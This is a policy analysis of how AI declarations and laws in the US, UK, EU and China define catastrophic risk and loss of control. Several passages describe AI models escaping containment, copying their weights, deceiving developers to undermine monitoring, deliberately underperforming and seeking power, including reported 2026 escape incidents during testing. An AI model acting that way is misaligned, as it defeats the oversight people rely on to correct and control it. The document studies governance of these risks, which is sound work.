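On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted another meeting in Paris, which produced a very different text. The Paris Call commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse and to risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Heads of government have therefore signed a text that includes both "misalignment" and "loss of control", the two central terms of the original concern.

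The published list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and states that the text remains open to others. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. Stanciuc reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but that the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

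The Dutch and Élysée copies of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy does not. Verification would allow one country to check whether another was keeping its promises.

The Paris Call is the strongest of these declarations on the fourth element. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down their models "including during training and internal use", so the promise applies before a model goes on sale. The signatories also want to share information about "AI control incidents", and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories describe the scale of the risk as "large-scale damages" and "inherently global", but they don't mention permanent harm or the lack of a reliable method of prevention.

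The developers' shutdown promise, however, covers only "model operations within their control". That leaves out copies that other people run after downloading a model's weights. It arguably also leaves out a model that has escaped, which is the main concern of people worried about loss of control.

Other promises depend on rules made elsewhere. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which means little in a country whose authorities have established none. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text does not specify who decides this. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the three organisations behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines, criticised the Paris Call as too weak. That criticism seems fair, although a company that signed and then resisted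 outside testing would at least have to reconcile this with its public promise.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement that would put human control at the centre. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asks nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". So far there is no treaty text, only four "guardrails":

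- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham's explanation of the proposal contains more of the original concern than the guardrails do. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems improve themselves without human direction, in ways people might not be able to understand or control. This would happen inside laboratories, before any release. The phrase "tipping point" also hints at a change that would be hard to reverse.

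The fifth element is clearest in a letter the government's AI Security Institute sent to Burnham the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's director and research director as writing that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques would work on more capable systems.

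The first guardrail calls for AI that does what people want, but the government's own specialists had just told the prime minister that nobody knows how to guarantee this. A guardrail consistent with their letter would have to specify what developers must not build until somebody finds out how. The published guardrails include no such limit.

The proposal came with a new Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and £500 million in the recent Budget for frontier-model testing, cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. New legal duties for AI developers will take longer. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

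### Does milder wording bring more signatures?

Twenty-eight countries backed the Bletchley declaration, which referred to catastrophe, and 87 backed the New Delhi declaration, which did not mention risk. This comparison appears to support the organisers who kept "extinction" out of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but the pattern is much less consistent when the other summit texts are included.

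| Text | How it describes the danger | Governments | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Models that "evade human oversight" | 27 and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing concrete | Dozens | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "potential security aspects" | 87 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
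| Call for Control, September 2026 | AI "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" | 20 and the European Commission's president | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "model misalignment, including loss of control" | 6, then 9 | No | No | Yes, after the first list |

A comparison of the countries behind the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations mostly shows who was invited to each summit. The Bletchley text lists the 28 countries "represented" at the meeting and does not record any that attended but refused to endorse it. Of these, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and Nigeria and Türkiye did not. The other 61 countries on the New Delhi list had not been represented at Bletchley, so their absence in 2023 cannot show that they objected to the word "catastrophic". One of them, New Zealand, later joined the Bletchley Declaration, which still contained the word.

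The host and the agenda probably explain much of the growth. New Delhi was the first of these summits in the Global South, and the declaration is largely about affordable access to AI, skills and scientific infrastructure. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes a shift towards "middle powers" and away from a Western agenda, and reports criticism that corporations had captured the event. A government with no frontier AI company has an obvious reason to sign a text about sharing AI's benefits, regardless of how the text describes the dangers.

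American support has not tracked the strength of the warnings either. The United States accepted "catastrophic" at Bletchley and "misalignment" at Seoul, then refused the Paris statement, which was much vaguer about danger. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president between Seoul and Paris, and the new administration said it objected to regulation and global governance. The Paris and New Delhi texts do differ on that subject. The Paris statement called for AI to take into account "international frameworks for all", while the New Delhi declaration, which the United States supported, promises to respect "national sovereignty" and repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary. The United States also signed a separate declaration with India the same week as the New Delhi summit, pledging an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Mild language about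 obligations may have helped to win American support, and so may the wish for closer relations with India, but the record does not show how much either mattered.

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, saying it was too vague about security and global governance. It then signed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about either, so the official reason cannot be the whole explanation. In November 2026 Britain also joined the Paris Call, another French text, which is sterner than the statement it had refused.

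The two Paris texts are the closest to a controlled comparison, since France hosted both meetings. Far more governments signed the first, milder text, but it came from a full summit. The second came from a meeting of about 50 participants, many of them from companies and research groups, and has been open for signature for only a few weeks. Signatories of the Call for Control wanted "mandatory pre-deployment testing", a tougher demand than any in the Paris Call, yet more than twice as many countries signed it. They may have found it easier to sign because it mostly describes what companies and the UN should do. Bahrain, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye signed it without having endorsed the much milder New Delhi text.

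The evidence that softer descriptions of the danger lead more governments to sign is weak. There is better evidence, though still not much, that at least one important government considers what a declaration would oblige each party to do.

The Manchester Compact should be a better test than any of these, because the G20 includes both the United States and China, and its membership is fixed, so Britain cannot raise the number of signatories by inviting more countries. Gold (2026) reports in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that in September 2026 Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that contrasted even with Xi Jinping's. If that remains American policy, British negotiators may have to choose between a principle of human control that everyone can sign and one that would require a halt to some AI development.

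## Catastrophe defined by numbers in United States law

None of the summit declarations specifies how much harm makes a catastrophe, but laws in California, New York and Illinois do. Under these laws, a risk from AI is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition comes from a Californian bill that legislative staff openly linked to human extinction, and two federal proposals have since used the same numbers.

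### Critical harm in SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation that had published the extinction statement a year earlier, co-sponsored it. That June, legislative staff explained the bill to Assembly members in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). They praised it as a framework for dealing with "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction", a phrase they took from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies.

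The bill's own term was "critical harm". In the June draft, this meant any of the following:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, in one incident or several related ones
- casualties or damage on that scale from an AI model that acts autonomously and does something that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it
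- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The definition set no number for "mass casualties". Its clause on autonomous conduct kept the AI as the source of the harm, and its last clause would have let a court consider disasters that the definition did not list. Extinction would clearly have qualified, and so would much smaller disasters.

The bill's duties were closer to the original concern than its definition was. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely and a written plan giving reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If such a risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it commercially. After actual harm or an imminent threat, the state's attorney general could have asked a court to order the model shut down or deleted.

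Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill covered only models whose computing cost more than $100 million, so the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million.

### The governor's veto

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom objected in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024) that the bill selected models by cost and computation instead of actual risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) quotes another complaint, that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed "in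 high-risk environments" or used for critical decisions.

Someone could accept all of these reasons without thinking the danger is exaggerated, and Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But judging AI by where people use it works better for a tool that diagnoses patients than for a misaligned model, which might be dangerous while its developers are still testing it.

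Newsom then convened an expert working group, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (California Governor's Office, 2025) calls the bill's contents "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust while encouraging innovation.

SB 53 still selects models by computation, the method Newsom had criticised. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists many provisions of the vetoed bill that SB 53 dropped, including the shutdown requirement, safety measures before training, independent audits and penalties tied to development cost. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered at least as much to the veto as the method of selecting models.

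### SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

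1. It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The weapons route normally involves a human culprit, while in the other two the AI itself can cause the harm. Of the three, evasion of control is closest to the claim that AI could cause human extinction.

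The law excludes risks from information a model provides if people could get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" might exempt a military AI system regardless of how many people it endangered.

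The definition covers development and storage, so it keeps the idea that the danger may begin before release, but it drops the idea that the harm cannot be undone. Destroying a billion dollars' worth of buildings would count even if their owners could replace them within a few years, while a permanent loss of humanity's ability to make its own decisions would not count if nobody died or lost property.

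### Duties, reports and penalties

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer sends summaries of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Any frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a report describing it, and a large developer must add a summary of its risk assessments. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects some employees who report it.

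Each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in their September analysis of *SB 53* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The law requires companies to describe their precautions, but it doesn't stop a company from releasing a model if it has found none that work. A developer could honestly report that a model posed a serious catastrophic risk and still release it if its own framework allowed that.

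Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before any harm has occurred. It counts only if the model deceived its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

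The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a false statement the law prohibits, or breaks its own framework. That maximum is 0.1 percent of the $1 billion damage threshold and less than 0.2 percent of any large developer's annual revenue. Under the June draft of SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation was at least $10 million, or at least 2 percent of that draft's $500 million damage threshold.

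These fines are for breaking the rules on disclosure and procedure. A company that caused a disaster would probably face much larger claims from victims, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact. But a $1 million fine would do little to deter a company from concealing a problem that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Four cases

Four imaginary cases show what the numbers include. In each one, a frontier model evades its developer's control, and there are no injuries or property damage beyond the deaths mentioned. The results depend heavily on how the law is worded. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of *SB 53*, the bill then set the threshold at more than 100 people and counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

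| Case | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies its weights to an outside server and harms nobody | Developer must report it | No report, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk |
| One incident kills 60 people | Below the catastrophic-risk threshold | Above the threshold |
| Ten separate incidents kill 30 people each | Above the threshold, if they form one scheme or course of conduct | Below the threshold |
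| Everyone dies | Above the threshold | Above the threshold |

The two versions lead to different results in every case except extinction. According to the September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. They made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis also mentions "narrowing and refining various definitions", but doesn't explain why legislators removed the reference to a scheme or course of conduct.

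That deletion matters most in the third case, where 300 people die, five times as many as in the second, although no single incident kills more than 50. The developer would still have to report each incident as a loss of control that caused death. But if ten terrorists had each used the model's help to make a chemical weapon that killed 30 people, nobody would have lost control of the model or stolen its weights, so the developer would arguably have nothing to report.

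A lawyer could argue that ten coordinated attacks are one incident, because the law does not define "incident". The lawyer could also argue that the first few attacks made a larger one foreseeable, and that the risk of that larger attack meets the legal definition of catastrophic. Both arguments depend heavily on a judge's interpretation. SB 1047 avoided this problem for cyberattacks by including "multiple related incidents".

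The second case kills 60 people and the fourth kills about eight billion, but both fall into the same legal category, and the maximum penalty for failing to report either is $1 million.

### Does a low threshold catch extinction too?

A defender of SB 53 can reply that a low threshold also covers larger events. Any foreseeable risk of killing everyone is also a foreseeable risk of killing more than 50 people, so a developer cannot leave it out. A judge can count 51 casualties without deciding which experts are right about extinction. Managers who think extinction is impossible may still have to admit that an escaped model could kill 60 people, and many of the precautions against that escape would be the same.

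This is a good reply to the claim that the law ignores extinction, but it is less convincing on what companies should do about the risk. After an accident that kills 60 people, a company can compensate the families and correct the fault, and regulators can learn from the mistake. Nobody can do any of this after extinction, so preventing it would justify much more expensive precautions. SB 53 does not require them, and a developer could comply while concentrating on the smaller disasters it considers most likely.

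The reply also assumes that the harm comes in one incident. People might instead gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, without any single event that killed 51 people or destroyed a billion dollars' worth of property. The most useful warnings may come from escapes that harm nobody. Legislators removed these from the reporting duty, unless deception makes them reportable.

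### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* gives the bill's original threshold for "critical harm" as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the bill, unlike SB 53, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

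MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised by adopting much of the Californian text. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the single incident, the three routes and the exclusions, so all four cases have the same result in New York as in California.

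Some of New York's rules are stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a large developer must file a statement of who owns it and whom to contact before building or operating a frontier model in the state. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

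In both states, legislators lowered the casualty threshold from about 100 people to just over 50 while weakening the law in other ways. The lower threshold makes the law look stricter because it covers smaller disasters, but it adds little to the burden on a company that only has to publish its own plans. Such a company benefits much more from the removal of an audit requirement or a ban on dangerous releases.

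Illinois restored one of the lost duties, independent audits, when its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act otherwise closely follows the Californian and New York definitions and thresholds. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that New York had dropped a similar requirement after heavy industry influence on the negotiations. The Illinois auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards, which is useful, but they won't decide whether those standards are good enough. The audits start in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

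### Federal bills with and without a death count

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, does not use a casualty threshold. It would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and those that refused would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would test for loss of control and other dangers, and would draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

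The bill's very broad definition of loss of control would cover the harmless escape that SB 53 mostly ignores, but without a number, officials would have to work out for themselves which failures deserved attention. The bill is nevertheless closer to the original concern, because the testing comes before release and the text names superintelligence. (Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence altogether.)

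In July 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which returns to California's 50-person and $1 billion thresholds. It also copies California's single-incident requirement and three routes, with small changes such as adding cyber weapons to the weapons route. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

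The FRONTIER Act would treat two of the four cases differently from SB 53. Developers would have to report loss of control even if nobody was hurt, including the harmless escape. Extinction would also carry more weight than an accident with 60 deaths, because the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether each model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering "the probability and magnitude" of both.

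Suppose one model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 60 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 0.06 expected deaths for the first model and 8,000 for the second. SB 53 puts both outcomes in the same category, although by this calculation the second risk is more than 130,000 times as serious. But the calculation is hard to use because nobody knows the real probabilities, and a company could claim benefits, such as cures for common diseases, large enough to outweigh almost any estimate of the risk.

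The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, so the fines for a single violation could equal the $1 billion damage threshold after 100 days. Reaching that sum under SB 53 would take 1,000 violations at the maximum penalty. In exchange, the act would override the parts of state law that it replaces, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets.

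### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

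Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as California's SB 53, but for a different purpose. In SB 53 the threshold determines which risks a company must assess, so a lower number means more work for the company. Anthropic's draft uses it to determine when the government may intervene, so any threshold limits the government's power, and officials who expected a model to kill 40 people could not intervene.

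Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports the complaint that the draft would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. This is a poor objection to thresholds in general, since a law on catastrophes does not make smaller killings legal. It is a stronger objection to a draft that would also prevent other officials from suspending the model.

Human extinction would clearly exceed a threshold of 50 people, but showing that it was "imminent" would be harder. Officials would have to convince a court that the danger was close, when experts disagree about whether it exists and a capable model might hide the evidence. The FRONTIER Act also requires imminence, and it would be the only federal route for stopping a model on these grounds. It would let the secretary act quickly by issuing a temporary order first and defending it afterwards, which could be decisive if a model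 was already copying itself to other computers.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noticed that the draft did not require it to consider the harm from not blocking the model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

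A reasonable argument for involving a court is that an official acting alone might suspend a model to punish a company for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a "capricious" executive branch had targeted the company. He considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. But under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

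An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

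## Systemic risk in the European Union and controllability in China

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable models through the broader idea of "systemic risk", without a death count like those in the American laws. Its supporting code of practice names loss of control as one such risk. Chinese officials prefer to say that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". Some Chinese wording comes closer to the extinction claim than anything in European law, but the EU has gone much further in attaching duties to its wording.

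### From product safety to systemic risk

The AI Act is essentially a product-safety law. It sorts AI systems mostly by use, so software that screens job applicants faces stricter rules than a spam filter. Newsom wanted a similar use-based approach when he vetoed California's SB 1047. But a general-purpose model has no single use, and a misaligned one might be dangerous whatever its customers did with it. Legislators therefore wrote separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk.

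The Act's list of definitions, *Article 3* (European Commission), sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
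- It must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

Human extinction would easily meet the second condition, but so would a large wave of disinformation. The definition does not distinguish between permanent and temporary harm.

The Act refers to control in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps judges interpret a law but imposes no duties. *Recital 110* (European Commission) repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control and alignment, so wording from a non-binding declaration entered a law in under a year. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. It describes harm on a much smaller scale, and its example of a chain reaction affects "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

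The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute), they warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the European Commission to update it.

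### The Code of Practice on loss of control

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They can decide that other risks do not apply to their model.

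The code's definition of loss of control covers even temporary failures, but its list of causes is much closer to the original concern. The list includes misalignment with human intent or values, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and AI that creates or improves other AI. These are the main steps in the argument that a capable system would resist correction, and the drafters did not replace them with milder terms.

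For loss of control, as for the other three risks, a signatory promises to:

1. develop scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity
2. define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and plan the safeguards each level would need
3. continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin
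4. justify that judgement in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
5. let qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find any.

Several provisions address the possibility that a model might work against its own developer. Testers must guard against models that deliberately underperform. Security staff must treat AI models, like disgruntled employees, as possible "insider threats", and confine the models in sandboxes so that they cannot copy themselves elsewhere. Companies must disclose the limits of their safeguards, for example if training a model to avoid bad behaviour makes such behaviour harder to detect later.

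The code is stricter about escapes than California's SB 53. If a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, the code treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days even if nobody is hurt.

The weakest part is the judgement about acceptable risk, because each company writes its own criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 AI companies' safety policies, which the code requires signatories to submit, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best company scored 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and most companies described open research questions rather than safeguards.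 Some companies have probably improved their policies since, but vague criteria make it easier for a company without a working safeguard to carry on when it should stop under the code.

### What the EU can enforce in late 2026

The EU has delayed much of the AI Act's original product-safety core, but the newer rules on general-purpose models are fully in force. The EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, in its official journal on 24 July 2026 (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

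Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the legal newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists loss of control among the risks that developers must address.

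The AI Office has few people to do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit.

The first test came almost immediately, in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Also that summer, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, "EU AI regulation enters the phase of real enforcement"). The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent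 formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell: "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

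The official's reading would let the EU punish a company after an escape like the one that hit Hugging Face, but enforcement would begin too late if people could not reverse the escape. Signatories to the code commit to managing risks throughout development, but if Scannell is right, the AI Office may have trouble enforcing that commitment before a model goes on sale.

The outcome was still open on 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's questions also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter describes an open letter in which three organisations, supported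 by Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves and call for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### Was the AI Act designed for existential risk?

Maxime Fournes, head of the campaign group PauseAI, told members of the European Parliament in February 2026 that the Act "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to build superintelligence. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that Benifei called loss of control a real threat at the same meeting. Fournes is right about the design, because the Act lets a company build a model as powerful as it likes if it can justify the risk.

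The best reply is that the code has since made the Act cover loss of control much more fully than its product-safety origins would suggest. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter call it "the best framework of its kind in the world". They are judging their own work, but the comparison with American law supports them. Unlike a company under SB 53, a signatory of the European code promises to stop if it finds the risk unacceptable. Few official texts contain such specific duties on loss of control.

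This is a better answer to the complaint that European law does not address the danger than to Fournes's complaint about a race. Under competitive pressure, a company has a strong reason to judge its own model acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, but would need staff who understand the model well enough to show that the company is wrong. If the company had not signed the code, officials would have to rely on the Act's more general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

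### "Controllable" AI in Chinese policy

The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*, covers more than keeping AI systems under human control. China's National Security Law of 2015 called for core information technology to be "secure and controllable", when the main worries were foreign suppliers and hackers. Chinese also uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. An official who asks for safe and controllable AI may want people to be able to stop a machine, which matches the concern about misalignment, or may only want the state to control the technology and what it produces.

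China's AI Safety Governance Framework is more specific. Version 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. It describes a possible future in which AI acquires resources, copies itself, seeks power and competes with people for control. This is recognisably the argument from instrumental convergence. The governance specialist Nicolas Miailhe said in an interview published by Zhang (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("If AI had a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), that China had issued version 3.0 in September 2026 and that it also explicitly identified the risk of losing control.

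The framework is technical guidance that can shape later standards and laws, but a company cannot be fined for breaking it. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plan for 2023, so binding rules may follow. The plan itself does not oblige developers to prevent a loss of control.

### Human survival in *Qiushi*

The most explicit Chinese wording appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

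*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the language as the journal's own view rather than a policy change. A party journal can show which ideas are acceptable and prepare officials for a new policy, but it cannot create a legal duty. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

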